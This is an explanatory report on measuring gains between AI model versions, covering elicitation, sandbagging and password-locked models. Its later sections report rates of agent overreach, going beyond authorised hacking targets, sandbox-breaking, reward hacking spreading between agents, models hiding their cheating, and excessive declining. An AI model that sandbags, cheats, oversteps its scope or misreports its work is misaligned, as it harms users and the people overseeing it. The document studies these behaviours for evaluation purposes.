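The old model solves 100 tasks and the new one 120, a gain of 10 points. The 160 tasks on which they agree contribute nothing to the gain. If *x* is the number of tasks only the new model solves, *y* the number only the old model solves and *n* the total, the standard error of the gain is

**√(x + y − (x − y)²/n) / n**

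The standard error of the gain is 3.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 16 points. If each model had tried a different random set of 200 tasks, the interval would run from about 0 to 20 points. Each model would then need more than 500 tasks to match the precision of testing both models on the same 200 tasks.

With several runs per task, the simplest method is a *paired bootstrap*. A computer draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results for each one. It calculates the gain, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the gains. The same method works for the interaction if the computer keeps all four results for each task. The computer must draw tasks rather than individual runs, because six runs of one task provide little information about other tasks.

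Zhang and Branson used a *paired permutation test*. If the new model were no better than the old one, swapping the old and new labels within a pair should make no difference. The test swaps labels at random and counts how often this produces a gap as large as the observed one. With one pair for each of eight datasets, there are only 2⁸ = 256 ways to swap the labels, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/256, or about 0.8%, even if the new model wins on all eight.

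The interaction is harder to measure than the gain because it combines errors from four scores instead of two. If those errors are independent and equally large, the margin of error for the interaction is 1.4 times the margin for the gain. A tester would need twice as many tasks to measure the interaction as precisely as the gain.

Pairing cannot correct for a biased choice of tasks. In its 2024 experiment, METR kept some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in each, and it warned that this may have exaggerated the differences between agents. At a launch, it is tempting to do the opposite and collect tasks that the old model failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so even the old model would do better on a second try.

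### Budgets and ceilings

An equal budget can restrict one model much more than another. In one of OpenAI's tests of attacks on recent browser flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol scored low because of the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Using that higher score for Sol reduces the gain from 33.5 points to 27.5. However, TNW reports that the 11.5% score came from an effort level that customers cannot buy for Sol.

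ARC Prize's policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but each of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize held Sol to the limit, some of the 54.9 points may come from Astra's larger budget.

In 2024, METR allowed its agents 500,000 tokens per task, by which point their scores had levelled off. A tighter limit would have lowered the most elaborate harness's scores, because it used about twice as many tokens per step as its second model also had to read everything. METR did not tell the agents about the limit, so it could later calculate how many tasks they had solved within any smaller one. Other testers can do the same and publish a curve of scores at different token limits instead of one score, although an agent that knows its limit might work differently.

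A benchmark's ceiling can also hide a gain. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-6.2, released in November, at 100.00%, so 0.05 points was the largest gain the benchmark could show. The standard harness would allow a better comparison, because Astra scored 37 points below the maximum there. The models could also be compared on efficiency. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the adapter at max effort, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. A later model could still improve on that.

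When scores are near the maximum, whether a new model gains more under the old settings or the new ones can depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose the model raises the score from 50% to 60% under the old settings and from 90% to 95% under the new ones. Its gain under the new settings is smaller in percentage points (5 instead of 10) but larger as a share of failures removed (half instead of a fifth). Testers should publish all four raw scores so that readers can make either comparison.

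### A protocol for launch day

A company or a careful individual could measure the gain on their own work as follows.

1. Before the launch, pick at least 50 past jobs at random and write a clear test of success for each.
2. Save the current harness, prompts and options, along with the exact version of the current model.
3. On launch day, run the old and the new model in the saved setup. These runs give A and C.
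4. Install the updated product and leave its options alone. Run the new model for D, then select the old model in the same product and run it for B.
5. Run every combination three times on each task, in random order and with the same generous limits. Hide the model's name from whoever grades the results.
6. Calculate the gain at fixed settings, the gain as shipped and the interaction, with a paired bootstrap for each.
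7. Read the records of every task whose result changed, and look for cheating, refusals, software faults and questions that nobody answered.

This comes to 600 runs, which would cost $1,200 at $2 each, slightly above the average cost per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. If the two models' results differ about as often as in the example above, 50 tasks with one run each give a margin of about 12 points either way. The repeats would narrow this margin somewhat, but a test of this size can detect only large gains.

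A tester who can run only two combinations should choose them based on the decision the results will inform. A company with its own harness needs A and C, while a customer who will accept the new product as it comes needs A and D. If the product no longer offers the old model, the tester can't measure B and can report only the split that changes the model first.

Testing on one's own tasks is worth the effort because the gain varies widely between benchmarks. In Astra's launch post, its score is 42 points higher than Sol's on Terminal-Bench Science and 0.3 points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.

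### What developers need to disclose

Outsiders can reproduce or interpret a published gain only if the developer reports the test conditions for both models. The footnotes to Astra's launch post list many of these conditions and show why each one matters.

- **The exact model.** Some scores listed under Claude Fable came from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. On one health benchmark, Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1 refused.
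- **The harness and prompt for each model.** On FrontierCode, which tests whether a project would accept an AI's code, Astra ran with an extra message asking for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the message resembles one in Codex and that it did not optimise it for the test. The footnote applies only to Astra's scores. If Sol ran without the message, part of Astra's 5.8-point lead on the main set may be due to the prompt.
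- **The effort level.** The post gives each model's best score across effort levels, so two scores in one row may come from different levels.
- **The limits.** Developers should give the caps on tokens, turns, time and money, and how often each model reached them.
- **The runs and the scoring rule.** Readers need the number of attempts, how the developer chose among them, and how it counted cheating, refusals and crashes.
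- **The old model's score under the new settings.** This is the score readers are least likely to find, and outsiders often can't measure it themselves.
- **Later corrections.** TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five metrics after publishing the post. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain what changed whenever they revise one.

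ARC Prize already publishes much of this for its own benchmark, including its testing code, each model's settings and replays of the games. It could complete the ARC-AGI-3 comparison between Sol and Astra by running Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games.

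## Should evaluators test a model as it ships or at its best?

Whether to test a model as it ships or at its best depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer choosing between two products needs to know how each performs as shipped. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may also need to know what a skilled and determined person could get it to do, which a test at the shipped settings can't show.

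Suppose a developer has promised extra security measures for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. In the developer's product, a new model completes 35% of them. After an engineer spends two weeks improving the prompts and tools, it completes 60%. If the developer tests only the product, it will release the model without the extra measures, and an attacker who spends two weeks making similar improvements may also reach 60%.

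### Why a default score can falsely reassure

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, describes a study in which researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI compared how well people and AI systems could hack a realistic environment. The AI systems could perform at the level of security professionals, especially in ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers had designed to draw out hacking ability. Someone who tested the same models in a plainer harness would probably have thought them less dangerous.

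Outsiders can't freely alter a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but they can still try prompts and tools. METR points out that it is hard to predict what many users will achieve with them. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model to fail a particular test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

An elicited score is only a lower bound on a model's capability, but a safety decision needs an upper bound. METR's example protocol for evaluating autonomous AI therefore adds a safety margin. Evaluators estimate how much further training or several more months of elicitation might raise the score, and compare the adjusted score with the danger threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, they either rerun every task until the interval lies below it (correcting for early stopping) or treat the model as having crossed it.

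Sometimes evaluators can't settle on a margin. In 2024 METR tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Judged by their scores alone, they were no better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. Small changes to the harness had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, but METR had not managed to fix them in about ten days.

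### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR's guidelines set out how to get from a default score to something closer to the model's best.

1. **Do the basics.** Train the model to follow instructions and use tools. Give it the best available harness, with at least room to reason, a command line and some way to manage long tasks.
2. **Practise on a development set.** Find out why the agent fails and fix what can be fixed. Continue until every major type of failure has had attention, or until fixing the five most important types only exposes new ones.
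3. **Run the test set.** Correct the failures that count as fixable and leave the rest.
4. **Look for warning signs.** These include memorised answers, very erratic scores and failures on easy tasks.
5. **Write a report.** Explain every run that fell short of the best score, and declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve performance dramatically.

Much depends on which failures count as fixable. METR divides them into three kinds.

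| Kind of failure | Example | What happens on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left | Testers fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | It counts as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Testers either correct it like a spurious failure, or try to fix it on the development set and then accept what remains |

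A spurious failure has a fix that works on nearly any task. An attentive person without expertise should be able to spot the failure, and the model should err in the same direction each time, such as by always assuming that tasks are easier than they are. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on another. For example, an agent that learns to check less may start to miss errors.

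These labels can change a score a lot. When METR classified 152 failed runs by GPT-4o, it judged 78 spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs. If an agent succeeded in half its runs and its failures had the same mix, counting the spurious ones as successes would raise its score from 50% to about 76%. That could be too high, because an agent that avoids one silly mistake may then reach a problem it can't solve. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the method can overestimate a model if testers wrongly call failures spurious. The method can also underestimate a model if an easily removed weakness never shows up as a specific failure that testers can correct.

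To discourage cheating, METR's guidelines do not allow testers to use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. METR also suggests having a second team try to beat the result. But it had not yet run a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Bounds on people and bounds on models

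Elicitation for safety has two purposes, which call for different evidence. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most that people could get a model to do by prompting it, building a harness for it or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation estimates the worst the model might do when inputs in real use bring out behavior that the tests did not.

To set an upper limit on what people could get a model to do, a developer hires a red team to stand in for them. This works if the team has more skill and labour than the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any lone terrorist, and they can read the same published research. But they can't stand in for the whole machine-learning community, which may find much better methods over the next few years. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve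 and add protections when the results get worse. Once a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't take them back, so a limit that was correct at release may be wrong a year later.

To set an upper bound on a model's capability, the developer has to rule out underperformance in the test. A model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and it has more opportunity to do so if it suspects it is being tested. It may also underperform because it habitually avoids harmful tasks, or because it imitates how a person would work when a different approach would get better results.

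One remedy is to test a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to comply with harmful requests too. This should remove a general reluctance, because such reluctance would show up in training. It may not remove sandbagging that is confined to a few important tasks. The other remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill itself, and this can fail in several ways:

- **The model sandbags only on the test.** Suppose a developer splits ten tasks at random, five for training and five for testing, and the only task about colluding with other AI systems lands in the test set. Training on the other five may do nothing to stop the model from holding back on that one.
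- **The trainers can't recognise the model's best work.** If people grade the attempts and can't tell a mediocre one from an excellent one, training won't reward the difference.
- **The examples are worse than the model.** Training it to copy human demonstrations may teach it a method that suits people and not AI agents.
- **The training doesn't work.** It may need more examples than the developer has.

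METR suggests checking the whole procedure on a model trained to hide its ability unless it sees a password. If the model scores as well as it did before that training, the elicitation has recovered the hidden ability. This is only partial reassurance, since ability hidden in another way might be harder to elicit.

### Agents that stop early

A model can also underperform with no hidden motive. In a June 2026 experiment, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, produce poems to please a judge, which was also Opus 4.6. The agent could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting poems for scoring, and each score used one *label* from a fixed budget. At the end, the researchers measured how well the agent's final prompt did.

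Agents with larger budgets used more labels but a smaller share of their budget. The researchers first tried to improve results by changing the prompt. They told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible, so a score of around 4 was far from the best it could reach, and advised it to keep trying very different hypotheses. The prompted agents did not use more labels, but they thought more about each one and finished with better scores. Telling GPT-5.5 only that high scores were possible raised its normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412 with 1,000 labels.

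The researchers then combined the prompt with four changes to the harness, at a budget of 10,000 labels.

| Change | What the harness did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder loop | Saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving it | In 13 of 15 runs the agent declared that it had run out of ideas or hit a plateau, on average with over half the budget left |
| Submission gate | Told the agent that the final test would unlock once it had spent 95% of its labels | The agent spent them, but wasted many by scoring old prompts again in large batches |
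| Handoff | Replaced the agent at each submission with a fresh one that had its predecessor's summary and files | Among the highest scores |
| Frequent compaction | Shortened the conversation history every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

Together, the prompt and the handoffs roughly doubled the default score at every budget. Some of this gain came from extra computation, because the comparison held the number of labels fixed but not the number of tokens. At 1,000 labels, handoffs and compaction both improved scores even though agents were already using nearly all their labels, and the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens.

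The prompt's statement that near-perfect scores were possible is partly a hint, because an ordinary user wouldn't know that about a new problem. Under METR's rules, a missing fact counts as spurious only if the same text would help on tasks in general, so a hint about one task doesn't qualify. However, handoffs also helped without the prompt, so the hint can't explain the whole gain.

Neither a long instruction to try really hard nor a manager agent that divided the budget among other agents helped in this experiment, although a script that prompted the agent to continue was associated with higher scores in Rodionov's games. This experiment covered only one type of task, and the best method seems to vary between tasks, so it is good evidence that a large elicitation gap can exist but not that most tasks have one.

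### The case for testing as shipped

Most people who use a model never tune it. Most Claude Code users didn't even switch back to high effort when Anthropic lowered the default. A score that depends on weeks of tuning would overstate what these users get.

Elicitation can also remove behavior an evaluator needs to measure. METR's list of spurious failures includes refusing on ethical grounds, trying to ask a person for clarification and waiting for approval. Treating these as fixable makes sense when the evaluator wants to know what a thief could do with the model, because a thief could train them away. But if the evaluator wants to know how often an agent will delete a customer's files by mistake, training it not to wait for approval changes the result.

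Testers also rarely put the same effort into each model they compare. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and did lighter elicitation for the rest. He also cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. If a tester used low elicitation on an old model and high elicitation on a new one, about 29 percentage points of apparent progress could come from the difference in elicitation. Spending equal hours on each model would help, but a newly released model might still be at a disadvantage because nobody has had time to learn how it behaves.

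The more a team tunes an agent to a benchmark, the less the score may reflect how well the agent does other work. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign of this problem. Comparing the scores won't catch a flaw that both sets share, such as automatic scoring that accepts code that isn't ready to use. Agents often wrote such code for the 18 real tasks in METR's *Research Update* (2025). A team could tune a harness until the agent passed many more automatic tests without making its code any more usable.

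The choice of harness may matter less for some safety measurements. Starace cites a study by Gringras that tested six frontier models in four deployment configurations and found only small effects on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same. This gives some support for testing ordinary behavior in a simple setup, but it doesn't show how far a determined attacker could get, since an attacker wouldn't be limited to those four configurations.

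### Do models have a large unused reserve?

How much this choice matters depends on the size of the elicitation gap. Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argued on the forum LessWrong that the gap is large and that people consistently underestimate it. He points out that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release. Developers have since moved on to each new model before anyone could fully explore the last one. If he is right, evaluators may not notice that models have crossed a danger threshold until the models are well past it.

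In the replies, one commenter made a good case that the gap had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now draws out much of the ability that is easy to reach. As a rough upper limit for messy work, he proposed assuming that with better elicitation a model could do as well there as on the kinds of task it trained on. Vast amounts of extra computation might give a current model the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at a much higher cost. Alfour answered that the gap had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and that spending an hour learning to write better prompts was still very worthwhile.

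Another commenter asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. In his experience, models failed because they weren't clever enough, and a prompt detailed enough for them to succeed contained a good deal of the human's own intelligence. Alfour replied that failing to think of an example today proves little, because people know far more about using models than they did three years ago, and he expects the same to be true in another three years.

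Evidence from programming mostly favours the sceptics. One of them noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a command line, compared with the higher published figure of 74%, and that METR's harness work in 2024 had added much less than OpenAI's post-training. Alfour objected that METR's failure to find large gains is weak evidence, because METR does not build coding agents commercially. But METR later found no significant advantage from using Claude Code and Codex, which come from companies that do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) adds that earlier checks with three other models had not shown major improvements either.

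The transcripts suggest that the agents could have performed better. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR thinks that minor changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, could make them moderately better. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does, but it doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon.

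The case that models have abilities they don't show by default is stronger outside programming. A 2023 study by Davidson and others, cited by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, found that some improvements made after the main training, including harnesses, improved performance as much as 10 to 100 times more training computation would. Developers have since trained many such skills into their models, so the figure may be a poor guide to what remains. But they have concentrated on coding, the work they sell most. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and attributed many of its mistakes to a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* adds that hard-to-check abilities, such as coming up with research ideas, may build up unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly.

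The reserve is therefore probably small for work that developers train and tune models to do, but it could be much larger for other work. This is a problem for safety evaluations, because many of them test abilities that developers have no commercial reason to draw out. Even the commenter who thought the gap was stable found it plausible that a decent effort could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

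Another suggestion from the debate is to take the best model from a year or eighteen months ago, elicit its capabilities as well as anyone now can, and compare it with today's models. If the older model came close, Alfour would have a strong case.

Alfour also notes that poor elicitation gives false reassurance, while publishing good elicitation methods helps everyone build more capable agents. Better data won't solve this problem. Evaluators could publish their scores and keep the most useful techniques private, but this would make the scores harder for outsiders to check.

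### What the EU requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for both kinds of test. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

The elicitation rules are in an appendix to that chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories must use techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so copying what competitors do may not be enough. The elicitation must at least:

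- match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and
- match the expected use of the model, for instance with an equivalent harness and tools. This includes products the developer is planning, and some that already use similar models.

The second requirement is close to testing as shipped, but it also covers expected future uses. If a company expects customers to run a model as an agent with access to their files, it can't test the model only in a plain chat window.

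Under the Code, testing teams should also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, well over the roughly ten days that proved too short for o1-preview. But the Code gives no figure for how much elicitation is enough, and a developer still has to judge how skilled the relevant misusers are.

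Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers had reported about their models. It records measures such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts at a question. Four of the eight (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

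### Choosing the test

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Will this upgrade help our staff? | As shipped |
| How often will the agent act without permission? | As shipped |
| Could a skilled attacker use the model to break into a network? | At its best, with a safety margin |
| Is it safe to publish the weights? | At its best, including fine-tuning, with a larger margin |

For a dangerous capability, one test is sometimes enough. If the shipped product crosses the threshold, the evaluator doesn't need elicitation to show that the model has the capability. If the elicited score plus a sound margin is below the threshold, the shipped product should be below it too. Neither shortcut works for propensities, because elicitation can make a model less cautious in one respect and more careful in another.

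Evaluators need both tests when the danger depends on how many people can use an ability as well as on how strong it is. Suppose an old model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks as shipped and 60% at its best, while a new one completes 55% and 62%. The gain is 35 points as shipped but only 2 points at best, so an evaluator who looks only at the best scores may conclude that the new model adds almost no risk. But attacks that used to require an expert with weeks to prepare might now need only a plain request, which far more people can make.

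## How far does a model go when nobody has set the limits?

Users who ask an agent to free up space on a shared system rarely list the files it may delete. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with a request like this, in which the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The deletion reflects the agent's propensity rather than its capability, so testers have to measure such behavior at the default settings.

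### Five things to count

"How far a model goes" covers at least five kinds of behavior, and a good score on one can hide a bad score on another.

| Behavior | What the tester counts | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acting or declining | Cases in which the agent takes no action | An agent that always declines does no harm but is useless |
| Going beyond the request | Runs with at least one action outside the authorised scope | A trivial overstep counts the same as a serious one |
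| Asking | Decisions needing approval on which the agent asked first | An agent that asks about everything gets a perfect score |
| Stopping | Runs the agent ends with the task unfinished and budget left | Stopping is correct if the task is impossible |
| Reporting failure | Failed or rule-breaking runs that the agent admits to | An agent that rarely fails leaves few runs to count |

OpenAI used the third measure for ChatGPT agent. A complete test would also count unnecessary questions. That is harder because someone has to decide which questions mattered. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue other parts of the job while it waits. If nobody replies, it makes assumptions about routine matters but holds off on consequential ones. A raw count of questions, such as how often Claude Code asks for clarification, doesn't measure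 whether an agent correctly tells routine matters from consequential ones.

A tester can score the last behavior by comparing the agent's own account with the record of the run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, caught five models cheating on hacking tasks in July 2026 and asked them about it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it. A user who relies on an agent's final message would therefore miss many of these cases.

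### When models decline to act

Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, studied the first behavior, using about 71,000 pairs of messages from Reddit and a discussion site called Moltbook. Each pair was a forum post and a comment that challenged it. The researchers sorted models' responses into substantive replies, brief acknowledgements and no action. They counted doubtful cases between the last two as acknowledgements, so the no-action rates may be slightly too low. Under the default prompt, the rates were:

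| Model | How it ran | Responses | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In Claude Code | 2,700 | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | In Codex | 279 | 21.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Without an agent harness | 5,000 | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without an agent harness | 10,000 | 0.1% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even the smallest sample, for Codex, has a margin of error of only about 5 points either way. But the models differ in harness as well as size, so the table compares complete setups rather than models alone.

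The task also measures something narrower than an agent's willingness to act. The default prompt asks what the original poster would probably write back, given the norms of the forum, and lets the model answer that a typical user wouldn't reply. Opus 4.7 may decline more often than Llama only because it predicts that more people would ignore their critics. The task doesn't require any tools. A second prompt cast the model as the poster and asked how it would respond. Opus 4.7 again declined most often, at 51.5%, and Llama never did, so the pattern doesn't depend on the exact wording. But the model was still playing a forum user, and it might decline at quite a different rate if it were deciding whether to send an email or change a file.

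Small cues in the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers kept the posts the same and changed only the community's name, Opus 4.7's no-action rate ranged from 42.7% for a Moltbook forum on AI to 97.7% for r/showerthoughts on Reddit. Follow-up messages affected some models more than others. Over four turns of conversation, Claude's reply rate barely changed, from 60% to 58%, while gpt-oss-20B's fell from 58% to 41% and that of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, rose from 73% to almost 100%.

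Most of the differences between models disappeared once the prompt set a limit. When told to decline every challenge, Opus 4.7 did so 93.5% of the time, Llama 94.2%, and the other four models at least 99.9%. All six always replied when told to reply to everything. Instructions that left some judgement to the model were less reliable. When the prompt allowed models to ignore comments made in bad faith, Llama still answered every one, though the researchers had fitted that wording to Claude's behavior.

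The paper also compared prompts that showed the model the challenge with prompts that said only that someone had replied. Claude and OpenAI's closed models declined more often when they could see the challenge, whereas most models with downloadable weights declined less often or showed no difference. The paper treats this as a test of visibility, but the second prompt also removes the information a model would need to write a sensible reply. The closed models are probably much larger too, so the difference between the two groups may have little to do with whether a company publishes the weights.

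### One product, three causes

The study also tried to explain a change within a single product. On r/buildapc, a forum about assembling computers, Claude Code declined 32% of challenges when the researchers asked for "opus" without specifying a version, which at that time gave them Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7 selected explicitly, it declined 7%. Zhang and colleagues divide the 25-point gap as follows:

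- about 2.5 points from the model version
- about 12.5 points from the harness without its system prompt
- about 10 points from Claude Code's default system prompt

The comparisons behind this split used 40 responses per setup, so the three parts correspond to about one, five and four responses. Each of these rates has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The total gap is probably real, since the Opus 4.7 rate comes from 1,000 responses, but the samples are too small to establish the size of any of the three parts. The researchers found almost no gap on the two Moltbook forums where they checked.

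Opus 4.7 declined about as often in Claude Code (7%) as it did without the harness (8%), so neither the harness nor its system prompt seems to have affected that version. If together they added more than 20 points for Opus 4.6, their effect depended heavily on the model. Upgrading to Opus 4.7 would then produce nearly the whole 25-point change inside Claude Code but very little of it without the harness. This may be why the paper's introduction attributes all 25 points to the change of version, while its appendix attributes only a tenth of them to it.

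A new version of a model can also be more reluctant than the old one. In the second prompt, where the model is the poster, GPT-5.4 declined 12.6% of challenges and its successor GPT-5.5 declined 40.5%. Both ran without an agent harness, so the difference can't be due to one.

### Rates of overreach and cheating

Declining too often wastes a user's time, but overreaching can harm people who never chose to use the agent. Four sets of results from 2026 give rates for current or recent models.

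After OpenAI's agents left the closed environment of a benchmark in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December, covers how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The AISI rates come from *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

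| Test | What counts | Conditions | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, scope | Going beyond the authorised target | Difficult or impossible hacking tasks; Sol without production safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol 48.2%, GPT-6 Astra 0.0% |
| Anthropic, sandbox | Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Deliberately weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 39%, Opus 5.5 3.3%, Mythos 5.2 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, cheating | Fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary | 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant | From 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
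| AISI, cheating | Exceeding the task's scope or breaking its rules | Hacking tasks; 475 runs for each OpenAI model | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Sol 12.6%, Opus 4.7 9.1%, Mythos Preview 7.8% |

The rates in different rows are not comparable. Sol overreached in 48.2% of runs in OpenAI's test and 12.6% in AISI's, although both used hacking tasks. OpenAI was looking for overreach and chose tasks likely to elicit it. Sol's chance of overreaching on a typical job is probably much lower than either figure, since most jobs can be completed and involve no hacking.

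Even zero cases in 100 runs can't rule out a true rate of almost 3%, so a company that ran the agent on thousands of such tasks might see dozens of cases. OpenAI's summary of the scope test mentions missing safeguards only for Sol, so if Astra ran with safeguards on, they may account for part of the improvement.

Gray Swan's rates have an advantage because one outside organisation tested 20 models from many developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. The order of models with similar rates is uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of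 interest.

### Spelling out the rules

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether a clear prohibition stops models from overreaching, using 22 models and 23 hacking tasks. With no rule against cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of runs. When the prompt listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%. Unclear limits therefore seem to explain most of the cheating, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest prompt.

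Four models cheated more when told not to. This may be chance, since the 1,518 runs allow for only one attempt by each model at each task under each of the three prompts. One more case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points.

Cheating also inflated the scores. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks under the plain prompt, but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

Seeing what other agents do can affect an agent's behavior as much as its instructions do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A low cheating rate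 when a model works alone is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave in a team.

### Capability and overreach can move apart

OpenAI's results for two successive models show that overreach doesn't have to increase with capability, even though a more capable model has more ways to overreach.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved (ExploitGym) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
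| Command-line tasks solved (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Made misleading claims about its own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |

Astra is better at hacking than Sol and much less likely to hack something it shouldn't. It also made fewer harmful mistakes on the computer tasks that OpenAI ran with and without Auto-review.

Some drops in cheating could be due to greater capability. Suppose an agent never cheats on tasks it can do honestly and cheats on 30% of the rest. If it can do half the tasks honestly, it cheats on 15% overall. A better model that can do 80% of them honestly cheats on only 6% overall, even though it still cheats on 30% of the tasks it can't do honestly. Testers can check for this by counting cheating only on tasks the model can't solve honestly, or by using impossible tasks. This problem affects OpenAI's scope test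 less than an ordinary benchmark, because the test includes difficult and impossible tasks.

Capability clearly rose across the three OpenAI models before Astra, for instance on ARC-AGI-3, but the amount of cheating stayed about the same. AISI caught GPT-5.4 cheating in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and Sol in 60, and chance could explain differences of that size. Astra was more capable than these models and overreached far less.

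Anthropic's models have also become both more capable and better behaved. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the rate of bad outcomes on OpenAI's computer-use test without Auto-review fell from 18.3% to 9.5%, while the score on AutomationBench, one of the professional benchmarks in Astra's launch post, rose from 17.4% to 31.4%. In Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

Models with similar ability can also behave very differently. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.7% and 73.8% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, yet Gemini cheated more than four times as often in Gray Swan's scenarios. Developers' choices in training probably explain much of the difference. AISI also thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, including the training meant to make it behave as intended, and not just on the model's ability.

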